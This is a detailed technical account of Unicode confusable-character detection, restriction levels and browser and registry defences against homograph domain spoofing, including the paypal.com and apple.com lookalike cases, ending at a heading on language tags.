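Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The table shows the computation for "paypal" in Latin letters and for a copy in which both a's are Cyrillic.

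| Step | Genuine name | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stored code points | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C | 0070 **0430** 0079 0070 **0430** 006C |
| NFD | No change | No change |
| Remove default ignorables | No change | No change |
| Replace with prototypes | No change | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C |
| NFD again | No change | No change |
| Skeleton | paypal | paypal |

The second step makes "admin" with a hidden non-joiner match plain "admin". Adding any number of tag characters to a name would also leave its skeleton unchanged.

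Skeletons let a service with millions of user names check a new name with little computation. The service indexes the skeletons of existing names and looks up the skeleton of the new one, instead of comparing the new name with every existing name. But the test can only class two strings as confusable or not, with no degrees in between. Also, if A is confusable with B, and B with C, then A counts as confusable with C, however different they look. The dotless ı and the ordinary i, for example, look the same under an acute accent, so they count as confusable without the accent too. The Consortium considered a score for how close two characters are but judged that it would need far more computation and better data.

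The file also maps only single characters, so the algorithm misses sequences that look alike only as a whole. For example, the Tamil letters sha and sa are normally easy to tell apart, but some very common platforms display them identically at the start of the word *shri*. The two spellings still have different skeletons, so the algorithm does not match them.

Right-to-left letters can also make two strings look the same in a left-to-right paragraph but different in a right-to-left one. In the Consortium's example, one string is a Latin A, the digit 1, a less-than sign and a dotted Hebrew letter, and the other is a Greek capital alpha, the Hebrew letter, a greater-than sign and the digit 1. In a left-to-right paragraph both appear as A, 1, < and the Hebrew letter, because the Bidirectional Algorithm reorders the second string and mirrors its sign.

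A variant called bidiSkeleton therefore takes the paragraph's direction as an input, arranges the characters in display order, and then performs the four steps. The Consortium now defines the ordinary skeleton as the left-to-right version of this procedure. Reordering changes nothing in strings without right-to-left letters, so a program can skip it for them.

### Three kinds of confusable

The Consortium also classifies confusable pairs by script. It publishes the scripts in which each character is used, and treats digits and other shared characters as belonging to every script. A string's resolved script set contains the scripts that all its characters have in common. The string is mixed-script if this set is empty and single-script otherwise. Established combinations, such as the Chinese characters and syllabic signs of Japanese, count as one writing system.

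| Kind of pair | Condition besides looking alike | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-script confusables | The two resolved script sets overlap | "paypal" and "paypaI" with a capital I |
| Mixed-script confusables | The sets do not overlap | "paypal" and "pаypаl" with Cyrillic а |
| Whole-script confusables | The sets do not overlap, and each string is single-script | Latin "scope" and Cyrillic "ѕсоре" |

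"Mixed-script" describes the pair of strings here, so Latin "scope" and Cyrillic "ѕсоре" are mixed-script confusables even though each uses a single script. Whole-script confusables like these are a special case of mixed-script confusables.

### Restriction levels

A program can also grade a single string without knowing what it might imitate. The Consortium defines six restriction levels, each accepting everything the stricter ones accept. The examples below assume the system also applies the Consortium's list of Allowed characters.

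| Level | What it adds | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII-Only | ASCII characters | circle | bücher |
| Single Script | Any string whose characters share a script or writing system | bücher | Tシャツ (Japanese for "T-shirt") |
| Highly Restrictive | Latin together with Japanese, with Korean, or with Chinese characters and Bopomofo, the phonetic script of Taiwan | Tシャツ | radioไทย (Latin and Thai) |
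| Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other Recommended script, except Cyrillic or Greek | radioไทย | pаypаl with Cyrillic а |
| Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | pаypаl, Toys-Я-Us | A word in Balinese script |
| Unrestricted | Characters outside the Allowed list | A word in Balinese script | Only what the system's own syntax forbids, such as a variable name that starts with a digit |

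SONY日本 is classified as Single Script, although it mixes scripts, because the Consortium counts Latin letters with traditional Chinese characters as one writing system. A Balinese word uses only one script but gets the lowest level because its letters are Restricted, and the program checks for Restricted letters first.

The levels also depend on the Allowed list to catch some forgeries. Unicode's sans-serif mathematical letters count as part of every script, so a "Circle" made of an ordinary C and five of these letters is single-script. It fails only because the mathematical letters are Restricted, since NFKC would replace them.

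A more serious weakness is that a forger can avoid mixing scripts. All five letters of "ѕсоре" are Cyrillic, so the name passes as Single Script, a stricter level than the harmless Tシャツ meets. The Cyrillic copy of apple.com exploited the same weakness. Detecting such a string requires comparing it with Latin names.

The standard describes how to find out whether a name has a lookalike in another script, but a positive result alone is not much use. The confusables data connect so many Latin and Cyrillic letters that the test would flag a large number of legitimate words, such as the Russian word сор ("litter"), which looks like the English "cop". The Consortium therefore recommends considering the context, such as the top-level domain. For example, a browser might warn about "сігсӀе", the Cyrillic lookalike of "circle", under .com but not under .рф, the Cyrillic domain for Russia. Even this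 rule needs care, because a legitimate name may use a different script from its top-level domain. Chrome and Firefox have each had to decide how far to apply such tests in the address bar.

The answer also depends on which characters a system accepts. "сігсӀе" needs the Ukrainian і and the Ӏ used in several languages of the Caucasus, so nobody could register it where only Russian letters are permitted. For this reason, the Unicode Consortium withdrew its ready-made file of whole-script confusables and described a procedure instead (*Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms*, 2015).

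### Numbers and email addresses

Digits need a separate test because a string can mix number systems without mixing confusable letters. The Bengali digit four (৪), for example, looks like an 8. A program can detect the mixture by subtracting each digit's value from its code point, which gives the code point of the zero in that number system. For the Bengali four, U+09EA minus 4 is U+09E6, the Bengali zero, while any ASCII digit gives U+0030. If the digits in a string give different zeros, the string mixes number systems.

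The Consortium combines these checks in a profile for email addresses. The part before the @ must be in NFKC, meet a chosen restriction level, use only one number system, and contain no non-ASCII characters other than Allowed ones. The sender's display name may mix scripts and include emoji, but it may not contain more than four combining marks in a row or bidirectional controls that could reorder the text around it. A provider can apply the profile when someone registers an address, and a mail program can underline a suspicious address or leave it unlinked.

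### Who decides what looks alike

The first data came from a program that Erik van der Poel ran over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs in the same font. Mark Davis later did the same for the fonts on Windows and the Macintosh. Volunteers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies, some of them native speakers of the languages concerned, contributed more lists. Reviewers then examined the candidates, mainly in the fonts that operating systems use for their own interfaces, and dropped a pair only if its members always looked different at common sizes. Finally, the Consortium extended the results so that if A is confusable with B and B with C, A also counts as confusable with C, as the skeleton algorithm requires.

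Unicode's confusables file has stayed about the same size for more than a decade. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data* (2014) counted 6,673 confusables in the draft for version 7.0, up from 6,156. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the independent developer paultendo, counted about 6,565 mappings in the data for version 16.0.

For version 18.0, the Consortium deleted many lines from the file that had never had any effect. Ken Lunde, who chairs its group on Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, had noticed that the file listed many compatibility ideographs, which are duplicates of Chinese characters that Unicode encodes for the sake of older standards. Their lines had no effect because the algorithm's first step, NFD, replaces the duplicates before the program consults the file. Roozbeh Pournader, one of the standard's two editors, then wrote a script to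 find all such lines, including one for the kelvin sign, which NFD turns into an ordinary K. Two of the lines paired Ȧ with Å and ȧ with å, although the algorithm had never treated a dot and a ring as confusable. Developers who read the file without following the algorithm would have treated the letters in each pair as confusable.

Version 18.0 also includes part of what the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode 18.0.0* calls "a large backlog of public contributions". David Corbett submitted suggestions through a web form in 2018 and 2019. Pournader selected those in which both sides were Allowed, ranking them as the most urgent because they could produce two valid names that look the same. He added a few more, for a total of 23 mappings, mostly in South and Southeast Asian scripts. For example, the Lao vowel sign ແ looks like two ເ signs side by side. Corbett's pairs had waited six years or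 more, during which a service that relied on the file would have missed them.

Other additions came from honest mistakes. The Consortium's database of local conventions, such as date formats, uses the vertical bar as punctuation in its syntax. Contributors sometimes instead typed a danda, the vertical stroke that ends a sentence in many Indian scripts. The database's committee asked for dandas to be added to the confusables file, and Scherer and Hadley list 25 new mappings to one or two vertical bars.

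A change in a letter's official shape can also require a new entry in the confusables data. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) record a decision to correct the sample glyph for the Arabic letter waw with ring. The committee also asked Pournader to add that letter and a looped waw used in mathematics to the data.

### Fonts and coverage

The file lists the same pairs for every font. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo used a program to draw 1,418 of those pairs across 230 fonts and score their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. Only 49 scored 0.7 or more. The other entries are not necessarily wrong, because a pixel score is a rough substitute for a reader's impression, and the Consortium deliberately keeps pairs that look alike only in some fonts. But a match in the file is weak evidence of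 how similar two names look on a particular screen.

He also searched for lookalikes that the file omits. Among 12,555 letters and numbers for which he had a font, he found 793 that scored at least 0.7 against a Latin letter or an ASCII digit. Nearly half were vertical strokes resembling l, i or j, and 21 scored above 0.95.

The total overstates the risk to systems that follow the standard, because his search covered any letter or number, including those of Gothic, Nabataean and other historic scripts that the Consortium's profile already restricts. The omissions matter more where identifiers may use nearly any letter, as in JavaScript.

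The Georgian letter ი (U+10D8) is a better example of a gap. All three defences missed it, and it is in everyday use. It resembles a Latin o, though less closely than the Cyrillic о does. ICANN's model rules for Georgian domain names permit it and do not block any lookalikes. paultendo found that it was missing from the version 17.0 confusables data and submitted it to the Consortium.

### Skeletons are only for comparison

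A skeleton is meant for comparing names, not for displaying or replacing them. A service that stored skeletons in place of names would change "Circ1e" to "Circle". The Consortium describes a skeleton as similar to a hash code, a value that programs compute only for comparison.

Skeletons may also change with each version of Unicode, because the Consortium can assign a character a new prototype. A service that keeps an index of skeletons has to rebuild it after every update, and two systems can exchange skeletons only if they use the same version. Before version 7.0, computing the skeleton of a skeleton could give a third string because of production errors, and the Consortium told users to rebuild their indexes then too.

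The file and NFKC also map some characters differently, which is a problem for developers who combine them. The file maps the long s (ſ), common in eighteenth-century printing, to f because it looks like one, while NFKC maps it to s, the letter it represents. paultendo found 31 such conflicts, including the long s, 16 forms of the capital I that the file treats as l, and 14 styled zeros and ones that it treats as letters.

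Both tables are correct, since one records appearance and the other meaning. If a service applies NFKC first, the conflicting entries have no effect. If it uses the confusables file alone, "teſt" matches "teft" instead of "test".

His remedy is to apply NFKC and then reject any name that still contains a character on a list of Latin lookalikes. He removed the entries that NFKC makes unnecessary and added eight missing characters, for a total of 613. This method suits a service whose names are all in Latin script, but it would reject most Russian names, since Cyrillic а, е and о are all on the list. The skeleton algorithm avoids this by comparing names with each other, so a Russian name is a problem only if it matches an existing one.

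### Changes of status

Unlike the IETF with domain names, the Consortium doesn't promise that an Allowed character will remain Allowed. It revises the data as it learns more about how people use each character, and the two joiners are among those that have lost Allowed status. A service that wants to keep accepting a character that has lost it must override the new data.

Many revisions have no practical effect. In April 2026 the technical committee discussed at length two Sundanese letters that modern spelling no longer uses, and decided to add the type Obsolete to them and to other historic Sundanese characters. Asmus Freytag, a participant, argued that recording such facts was useful even if the resulting status did not change.

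The data also depend on the character set's release schedule. In July 2026, a month before the new version of the standard appeared, the Unicode Consortium postponed the Chisoi script to version 19.0 and had to remove 40 characters from the security files.

### What conformance means

A developer may conform to the standard either by following a part of it without change or by stating exactly how they depart from it. The statement must name any characters added to or removed from the list of Allowed characters, list any changed confusable mappings, and describe any changed behaviour for script mixing, restriction levels and mixed numbers. A developer may also claim conformance to a single function, such as detecting mixed numbers, and ignore the rest.

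Two conforming products can therefore disagree about the same name, a problem Fältström complained of in the Consortium's domain-name standard. Here, though, a customer can at least ask for the list of differences. The Consortium lets each product decide what to do when it finds a confusable name, so a product that detects the false paypal.com and shows it to the user without a warning still conforms.

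## What browsers show in the address bar

In February 2005, nearly every browser that supported non-ASCII domain names displayed a false paypal.com without a warning. The Shmoo Group, a hacker collective, demonstrated this on 6 February at the ShmooCon convention in Washington, and Roberts (2005) reported it for the IDG News Service the next day. The second letter was a Cyrillic а, so the link led to xn--pypal-4ve.com. The deception also worked on the encrypted connections that banks and shops use. Scovetta (2005), in *International Domain Name [IDN]* reproduced the group's advisory, in which Eric Johanson listed Firefox 1.0, Safari 1.2.5 and Opera 7.54 among the vulnerable browsers. Internet Explorer was safe only because it needed a plug-in to open non-ASCII names.

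The group had notified vendors on 19 January. Opera answered that it had implemented the standard correctly and would change nothing. Neither Apple nor Verisign, the registry for .com, had replied when the advisory came out. Scovetta, a developer at Computer Associates, posted a stopgap script that blocked visits to any domain name containing characters other than ASCII letters, digits, dots and hyphens. It would have blocked the false paypal.com, but also every genuine non-ASCII name.

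Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, at first did much the same. According to Netcraft, an internet security firm, its developers switched off support for non-ASCII names by default, though they called this unsatisfactory in the long run. They mainly blamed registries and registrars for letting people register lookalikes of existing names. They soon changed Firefox to open non-ASCII names but display them as Punycode. Users could now see that something was odd about the false paypal.com, but a genuine Chinese or Russian name also looked like a random string.

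### Mozilla's list of trusted domains

By July 2005 Mozilla had a more selective rule. CircleID reported that Firefox displayed non-ASCII names in their own script under 21 top-level domains whose registries Mozilla trusted, and as Punycode everywhere else. To join the list, a registry had to write to Gervase Markham, who ran Mozilla's policy on these names, and show him a published list of permitted characters. If that list contained lookalikes, the registry also needed a way to keep lookalike names from going to different owners. Mozilla used the Unicode Consortium's confusables list and "common sense" to decide which characters were lookalikes.

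Mozilla also listed characters that made Firefox show Punycode under any domain. Two of the first were the division slash (U+2215) and the fraction slash (U+2044). The owner of example.org can create any name below it, including "paypal.com∕login.example.org", which is a single domain name because its slash is the division slash. A reader would take it for a page at paypal.com.

Mozilla's *IDN-enabled TLDs* reprints Neil Harris's defence of the list of trusted domains. He pointed out that the list took about ten lines of code and needed no large tables in the browser. It also dealt with lookalikes inside the Latin alphabet, which a ban on mixing scripts would miss. Harris expected it to push registries into publishing their policies. The Polish registry at first refused, arguing that Mozilla had no right to decide the rules for .pl. By April 2008 the list had 31 domains, including .pl, but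 .com, the largest domain, was still missing.

Registries, however, control only the names they sell. *Mozilla Implements TLD Whitelist for Firefox in Response to IDN Homographs Spoofing* (Harris, 2005) quotes and answers a message in which Florian Weimer made this point. Weimer also called lookalikes "a complete non-issue" because, he argued, people do not judge websites by their domain names. His point about registries proved correct. Firefox applied no checks of its own to names under a listed domain, and Mozilla later received a report that the browser displayed addons.mozilla.org in a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters. Firefox showed the same mixture as Punycode under .ru, which was not on the list.

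The accuracy of Mozilla's list depended on what registries told Mozilla about themselves. Mozilla eventually added .com, .net and .name after Verisign assured Mozilla that it had dealt with the dangerous names registered in earlier years, but Johanson found that Verisign had not. Mozilla's *Homograph domain spoofing in .com, .net and .name* (2013) announced that Firefox 22 removed all three because a number of those old registrations were still valid.

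### From a list to a rule

By then Mozilla was already replacing the list. Many registries had never applied to join it or had not satisfied Mozilla, so non-ASCII names did not display properly in their domains, and ICANN was about to open a large number of new top-level domains. Markham (2012) sent a rule-based replacement, *Proposed new Firefox IDN display algorithm*, to the IETF's mailing list for comment in January 2012. It shipped in Firefox 22 in June 2013.

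Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* sets out the rule Firefox applied to every top-level domain not on the list. Firefox displayed a label in its own script only if every character was acceptable in identifiers and the label met the Consortium's Moderately Restrictive level, which rules out Latin mixed with Cyrillic or Greek. It also displayed a label in Punycode if the label mixed number systems, repeated the same combining mark, or mixed simplified-only and traditional-only Chinese characters.

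The rule let through names written entirely in one foreign script, such as the Cyrillic "ѕсоре". Markham accepted this because Chrome and Internet Explorer had the same gap and nobody had reported harm from it. He also thought a browser could not detect such names, because it has milliseconds to decide and no database of registered names to compare them with.

Johanson disputed this in Mozilla's *SecReview*, the record of a February 2013 security review. He argued that registries are in the business of selling names and have no authority to decide who is infringing on whom. Under ICANN's dispute policy, most trademark cases go to agreement, arbitration or a court before anyone cancels a name. He wanted a central body such as ICANN or the Unicode Consortium to publish one policy for all browsers. Markham replied that a registry can check a name once, at registration, whereas browsers would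 repeat the check millions of times a day. Both had a point, since registries have better information but browsers have more reason to protect users.

Mozilla then tested the new rule on almost 900,000 non-ASCII names in .com. The rule rejected around 20,000 of them, for reasons listed in Mozilla's *IDN*.

| Reason for showing Punycode | Names |
|---|---|
| Simplified and traditional Chinese characters in one label | 10,766 |
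| A character outside the Consortium's recommended set | 9,874 |
| A forbidden mixture of scripts | 154 |
| A breach of the rules for right-to-left text | 100 |
| A character newer than the tables of IDNA2003 | 29 |
| The same combining mark twice in a row | 28 |
| Two number systems | 1 |

Most of the 154 mixtures were imitations of names like amazon and google, the kind of label the rule was meant to catch. About half of the second group contained the katakana middle dot (・), an ordinary Japanese punctuation mark. Mark Davis told Markham that its absence from the recommended set was a production error. Davis also said that the Chinese test makes no sense for Japanese names, which use both kinds of character, and that a browser cannot determine a label's language from the label alone. Mozilla dropped the test and allowed the dot, which reduced the total to about 5,000. Thai volunteers looked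 at the repeated marks and found typing errors.

About three quarters of the rejections had therefore come from two mistakes about East Asian text. Mozilla found them only because it had a list of real names to test. The old list of trusted domains stayed in use until Firefox 43. According to Mozilla's *Eliminate the IDN TLD whitelist*, switching it off earlier would have made the address of the Vietnamese site nam-việt.vn appear in Punycode, because the Unicode Consortium did not yet recommend all the accented letters of Vietnamese. Unicode 8.0 corrected that.

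### Chrome's rule for all users

Chrome used to decide how to display a domain name based on the user's language settings. A Cyrillic name appeared in Cyrillic only if the settings included a language written in that script, and otherwise appeared in Punycode. The owner of a Russian domain could not know how many visitors would see its name in Cyrillic. In 2016, Chrome 51 stopped using the language settings and adopted one rule for all users, similar to Firefox's.

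The new rule was stricter than Firefox's in that a label combining Latin with another script could use only the unaccented ASCII letters from Latin. Chrome also tested for mixed-script confusables. This test caught "gօօgle" with two Armenian letters in place of the o's, a combination that the script rule allowed at the time. The developers tried a test for whole-script confusables, but turned it off because it would have blocked the Russian domain .рф, the German word *bücher* and the Swedish name *färgbolaget*.

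*Implement a new IDN display policy*, the record of the change in Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, gives the results of a trial on registered names.

| Domain | Non-ASCII names tested | Shown as Punycode |
|---|---|---|
| .com | About 1 million | About 0.2% |
| .xyz | 200,000 | 48 |
| .jp | 25,000 | 3 |
| .рф | About 860,000 | None |
| .みんな (Japanese for "everyone") | About 25,000 | None |

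In .com, 94% of the hidden names (2,050) contained a character outside the permitted set, so the rules on script mixing and lookalikes hid very few. The trial measured how rarely the rule would inconvenience domain owners, but not how many lookalikes would get past it, and a conspicuous one turned up within a year.

### The all-Cyrillic apple.com

In 2017 the developer Xudong Zheng bought the domain xn--80ak6aa92e.com, which Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed as "аррӏе.com". All five letters before the dot are Cyrillic, so the name mixed no scripts. In *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, Zheng (2017) found it indistinguishable from the real apple.com in the font used by Chrome and Firefox.

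Zheng reported the problem to Google and Mozilla on 20 January. Google's developers fixed it on 24 March, and the fix was reaching users in Chrome 58 when he published his account on 14 April. Chrome now showed Punycode if the Cyrillic letters in a label all came from a set of 22 that resemble Latin ones and the top-level domain was ASCII. This added about 2,800 .com names to those shown in Punycode, more than doubling their number. Jungshik Shin, the Google engineer who wrote the fix, called it an ad hoc measure until he could persuade the team behind Safe Browsing, Google's service that warns of dangerous sites, to take on the problem. He also admitted that Safe Browsing might be too slow to stop an attack on one person within hours of a domain's registration.

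Mozilla declined to do the same. In *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, Mozilla's public record of Zheng's report, one developer proposed banning the letter ӏ, and two others rejected this because the letter could occur in genuine Cyrillic names. Markham then argued against Chrome's method too. Some registries already make sure that a name and its Cyrillic lookalike have the same owner, and he saw no reason to penalise their customers for the carelessness of others. He added that if Russians had invented the internet and Latin script had arrived late, people using Latin script would be annoyed to see browsers treat their names as suspicious for resembling Cyrillic ones. He also said he had never seen anyone lose anything of value to such a lookalike.

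Other participants answered that registries had not shown competence so far, that they have no say over subdomains, and that users cannot choose a better registry for the sites they visit. Markham advised concerned companies to pick a top-level domain with stricter rules, but that does nothing for customers of the many companies that stay in .com. Mozilla still kept its position, and told Krebs on Security (2018) that registries were best placed to deal with the problem because they had all the necessary information.

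Safari displayed Zheng's domain as Punycode. According to Markham in 2013, Apple had disabled Cyrillic and Greek domain names by default, so legitimate Russian and Greek names also appeared as Punycode. Internet Explorer displayed a script only if it belonged to one of the computer's system languages, so it remained vulnerable on computers set up for Russian. Participants in Mozilla's discussion reported that Edge asked users whether to allow a script the first time they encountered it. Microsoft has since rebuilt Edge on Chromium, the same code Chrome is built on.

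Mozilla has moved towards Google's approach since then. Mozilla security engineer Daniel Veditz wrote in a later bug report that Chrome's comparison with the skeletons of popular domains was "the best practical solution". Mozilla's *Fix even more IDN spoofing cases* records that by 2024 Firefox's developers had imported Chromium's test cases, with some switched off. That August, in Mozilla's *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working*, they described new limits on individual characters. Firefox would accept ə, a letter of Azerbaijani, only under .az, the Catalan middle dot only under .cat, and the Icelandic eth and thorn only under .is and .fo. One engineer repeated that Mozilla was unwilling to break all Cyrillic names under domains without a Cyrillic connection, and another announced a fix for "аррӏе.com".

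### Chrome's current algorithm

Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* describes the current policy. Chrome examines each label of a domain name separately, first converting its Punycode to Unicode. The documentation still specifies transitional processing for this step, although the major implementations have abandoned it, as Davis and Suignard reported. Chrome then applies the tests below in order and displays the label as Punycode if it fails any of them.

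| Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The conversion succeeds | A label that starts with a combining mark |
| Every character is on the Consortium's Allowed list | "bloɡspot" with the phonetic letter ɡ |
| No character is on Chrome's own list of exclusions | |
| Any mixture of scripts is an approved one | "pаypаl" with Cyrillic а |
| All digits come from one number system | European and Bengali digits together |
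| No mark is invisible | The same accent typed twice over one letter |
| No character appears in an unusual place | A middle dot outside the Catalan l·l |
| The label is not a mixed-script confusable | |
| The label is not a whole-script confusable | аррӏе.com |
| The label is not made up only of digits and their lookalikes | A 2 followed by the Cyrillic з |
| The label matches no dangerous pattern | Latin letters around the katakana ノ, which resembles a slash |
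| The name does not match a well-known domain | googlé.com |

The rule on mixing scripts is stricter than it was in 2016. It now follows the Consortium's Highly Restrictive level, so ASCII letters can no longer be mixed with Thai or Armenian ones. This rule would reject the "gօօgle" with Armenian letters before it reached the test that once rejected it.

The whole-script test uses the top-level domain as context, as the Consortium recommends. Chrome shows "аррӏе" as Punycode under .com but not under .рф, and it makes exceptions for ASCII top-level domains known to host many Cyrillic names, such as .ru and .ua. Last, Chrome compares the name with well-known domains by removing its accents, computing its skeleton and checking whether a top domain has the same skeleton. Markham had asked Johanson in 2013 what second string a browser was supposed to compare a name with, and Chrome takes it from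 a list of popular sites.

Chrome also has a full-page warning that blocks a visit and asks whether the user meant another site. It appears when the name has the same skeleton as one of the top 500 domains or a site the user has recently engaged with. The warning can therefore protect customers of a small local bank, provided they have used its real site in that browser before. Chrome skips the warning for sites the user visits often, for names on a built-in list, and for names that redirect properly to the site they resemble, since companies buy lookalikes of their own names for protection. The check runs on the user's device, so Google does not need to learn which sites the user visits.

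### What registries must do

Registries could prevent most of these cases before they reached a browser. ICANN's guidelines have barred most mixtures of scripts since 2005. By 2013, according to Markham, almost all registries refused names that swapped a single letter for a lookalike, so nobody could newly register the Shmoo Group's imitation of paypal.com. For older names that didn't conform, a draft revision by ICANN (2017) left the decision to registries, asking them to state publicly whether and when the names would stop working.

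The 2017 draft also allowed, but did not require, registries to use the Consortium's standard to block confusable names. Vittorio Bertola, who took part in Mozilla's discussion, urged Mozilla's developers to tell ICANN that the draft should use "must" instead of "may".

The guidelines were firmer on variants, which are labels that a registry's own table treats as equivalent. ICANN (2018) required a registry either to reserve a variant for the owner of the original name or to block it. ICANN (2022) kept this rule and its rule on activating variants, but marked both "Deferred".

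ICANN is stricter in the root zone, where it controls the names itself. Its rules for Cyrillic top-level domains (ICANN, 2025) follow chains of resemblance across scripts. The Latin rules treat ss and ß as variants, and the Greek rules treat ß and β as variants. Because the Cyrillic letter ѕ looks like a Latin s, the Cyrillic rules had to list a double ѕѕ as a variant of both ß and β. ICANN's draft guidebook for new top-level domains (ICANN, 2024) allows variants of a non-ASCII domain to go only to the applicant for the original. If the rules block a string, its applicant receives a warning of likely disqualification and may challenge only the calculation.

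Below the top level, some registries bundle or block lookalike names, but Zheng was able to register his lookalike of apple.com under .com fifteen years after Gabrilovich and Gontmakher described the attack. Country-code registries mostly set their own rules, as the Polish registry reminded Mozilla. A browser vendor therefore cannot assume much about a name just because a registry accepted it.

### How well the defences work

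In *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) tested browsers from the outside, without relying on their documentation. They built a tool that fed more than 9,000 test domain names to versions of Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Edge and Internet Explorer, and of mobile Chrome and Safari, dating from January 2015 to April 2020. Every browser had gaps that would let a forger imitate a chosen site. Newer versions were not always stricter, and Chrome had resumed displaying some lookalikes that it had previously hidden.

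They also ran a user study and found that the lookalikes which got past the browsers were still highly deceptive to people. This counts against relying on readers of a script to recognise near-lookalikes within it, as Markham had hoped they would. However, the tests ended before Mozilla's 2024 changes, and they measured what a forger could do, not how often forgers use the gaps.

The evidence on that question is mostly anecdotal. Mozilla later received a report of a real phishing site, rīpple.net, which copied ripple.com and, according to the person who reported it, also got past Chromium. A list of popular domains protects only the sites on it, which may explain why Chromium missed this one. A Mozilla developer wondered why the criminals had used the accented letter when ripple.net was for sale. His question fits the Unicode Consortium's view that the great majority of deceptive addresses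 contain no unusual characters.

### The cost to other scripts

Showing domain names as Punycode protects people who read Latin letters, but it can make legitimate names in other scripts unreadable. The Russian word сахар ("sugar") consists entirely of letters that resemble Latin ones, so Chrome's rule would show сахар.com as Punycode, though not сахар.рф. When Mozilla's developers discussed the 2,800 names that Chrome's fix displayed as Punycode, Veditz asked how many were genuine and how many were demonstrations like Zheng's, and nobody could say.

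Chrome's two rules together hid only about half a percent of the non-ASCII names in .com. But the losses fall on particular languages, and they grow when vendors restrict individual letters. Because Firefox limits ə, it shows an Azerbaijani company's .com address as Punycode if the name contains that letter, even though the spelling is normal. Turkish and related languages have the same problem with the dotless ı. A Mozilla engineer noted that no general rule could block "mozılla.com" without breaking genuine Turkic names under international domains.

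Punycode can also make deception easier. As Veditz pointed out, Punycode names tend to look alike and mean nothing to people who could have read the original. A Greek customer who knows his bank's address as xn-- followed by a jumble of letters is unlikely to notice a different jumble. Showing too much Punycode therefore makes the names of Greek or Russian businesses easier to forge, while ASCII names are unaffected.

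Several users in Mozilla's discussion wanted Firefox to show Cyrillic only to people who read it, as Edge then did. One of them argued that names in an alphabet he could not read were useless to him, so he would lose nothing if Firefox hid them, and he would be protected. That is true for him, but language settings are a poor guide to what people can read. Many Russian speakers run their computers in English, and people share machines. The method also doesn't help people who read the script, because they would still see a perfect copy of the real name. In Japanese, the kanji 口 ("mouth") and the katakana ロ are hard to tell apart in most fonts, and ordinary Japanese names mix the two scripts.

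Chrome's method seems the best compromise so far, because it hides a name only when there is a specific reason to suspect an imitation. It still assumes that the Cyrillic name imitates the Latin one, which is usually correct for .com, where most of the famous targets are.

### Links in running text

Before an address reaches the address bar, a program often has to recognise it in a message and turn it into a link. Many programs do this badly for non-ASCII text. The Unicode Consortium (2026) gave the example of a sentence ending in "example.com/αβγ/δεζ?θικ#λμν." A widely used email program ends the link partway through the Greek, while others include the sentence's full stop in the link, so users insert spaces to keep it out. *A chance to improve UA*, a message to an IANA mailing list about making software accept all valid domain names, attributes part of the problem to developers who believe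 that addresses can contain only Latin letters.

Unicode Technical Standard #58, *Unicode Link Detection and Formatting* (Davis and Scherer, 2026), defines how a program finds where a link begins and ends, and which non-ASCII characters after the domain name it must still convert to codes. Programs commonly replace each Devanagari character with nine ASCII ones, so the title of the Hindi Wikipedia's article on Mahatma Gandhi, twelve characters and an underscore, becomes a string of 109. Under the standard, a program can leave such a title readable because other programs that follow the standard can find where the link ends. The Unicode Consortium published the standard in 2026 and now updates it with each new version of Unicode. Davis and Scherer edited the current version, dated 31 August.

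## Deprecating characters that cannot be removed

The Unicode Consortium cannot remove a character that it has published, whereas a registry can refuse names that contain a troublesome letter and a browser can show them as Punycode. The most the Consortium can do is deprecate the character, which means advising people not to use it. It deprecated the tag characters in 2008, but lifted the deprecation for most of them in 2015 because it expected to find another use for them.

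### The stability policies

Since version 2.0, the Unicode Consortium has promised never to remove a character. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 had no such guarantee, and they are partly incompatible with later versions because the Consortium was merging its character set with ISO/IEC 10646, the equivalent international standard. The Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard* adds other guarantees, each starting from a particular version.

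| Guarantee | From version | What cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2.0 | A character keeps its code point, and no other character ever receives it |
| Name | 2.0 | A character keeps its name |
| Identifiers | 3.0 | A string that is a valid identifier under Unicode's default rules stays valid |
| Normalization | 3.1 | Normalized text stays normalized, and no character gains or loses a decomposition |
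| Noncharacters | 3.1 | The 66 code points reserved as noncharacters never become characters |
| Case folding | 5.0 | Two identifiers that match when a program ignores capitals continue to match |

The Consortium could not have settled the IETF's complaint about U+08A1, the Arabic beh with hamza, by declaring it equivalent to the two-character spelling. It had already published the letter without a decomposition, and the normalization guarantee prohibits adding one later.

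The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance*, the chapter of the standard that defines its requirements, calls a property immutable if nobody may correct even a clerical error in it. Character names are immutable, so the official name of U+FE18 still contains the misspelling "BRAKCET", and the Consortium could only add an alias with the right spelling. As it learns more about a script, the Consortium may revise other properties, such as a character's direction, case mappings or sample glyph. It may not change the character's identity, for example by turning A into B. The guarantee for identifiers does not cover the list of Allowed characters in the security data.

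Characters cannot be removed because nobody can update all the world's software and documents at once. A file may last decades longer than the program that wrote it, and new phones exchange messages with old ones. If the Consortium gave a withdrawn code point to another character, old documents would change meaning without anyone editing them. Each version instead contains everything in the previous one, so developers can upgrade without checking whether stored text is still valid.

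### What "deprecated" asks of software

The Unicode Consortium defines a deprecated character as one "whose use is strongly discouraged", usually because it has a design flaw or causes trouble in software. Deprecated characters stay in the standard indefinitely so that text that conformed when it was written still conforms. Obsolete characters, by contrast, have dropped out of modern writing, but the Consortium does not object to historians using them.

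The character database marks each deprecated character, so a program can easily recognise one. The standard applies the same rules to it as to any other character, so the program need not reject it, replace it or warn the user, and most programs pass it along. Identifiers are the exception, since the security data restrict deprecated characters in them.

Deprecating a character is in effect a request that writers and format designers avoid it, and someone who wants to misuse it has no reason to comply.

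### Tags for marking languages

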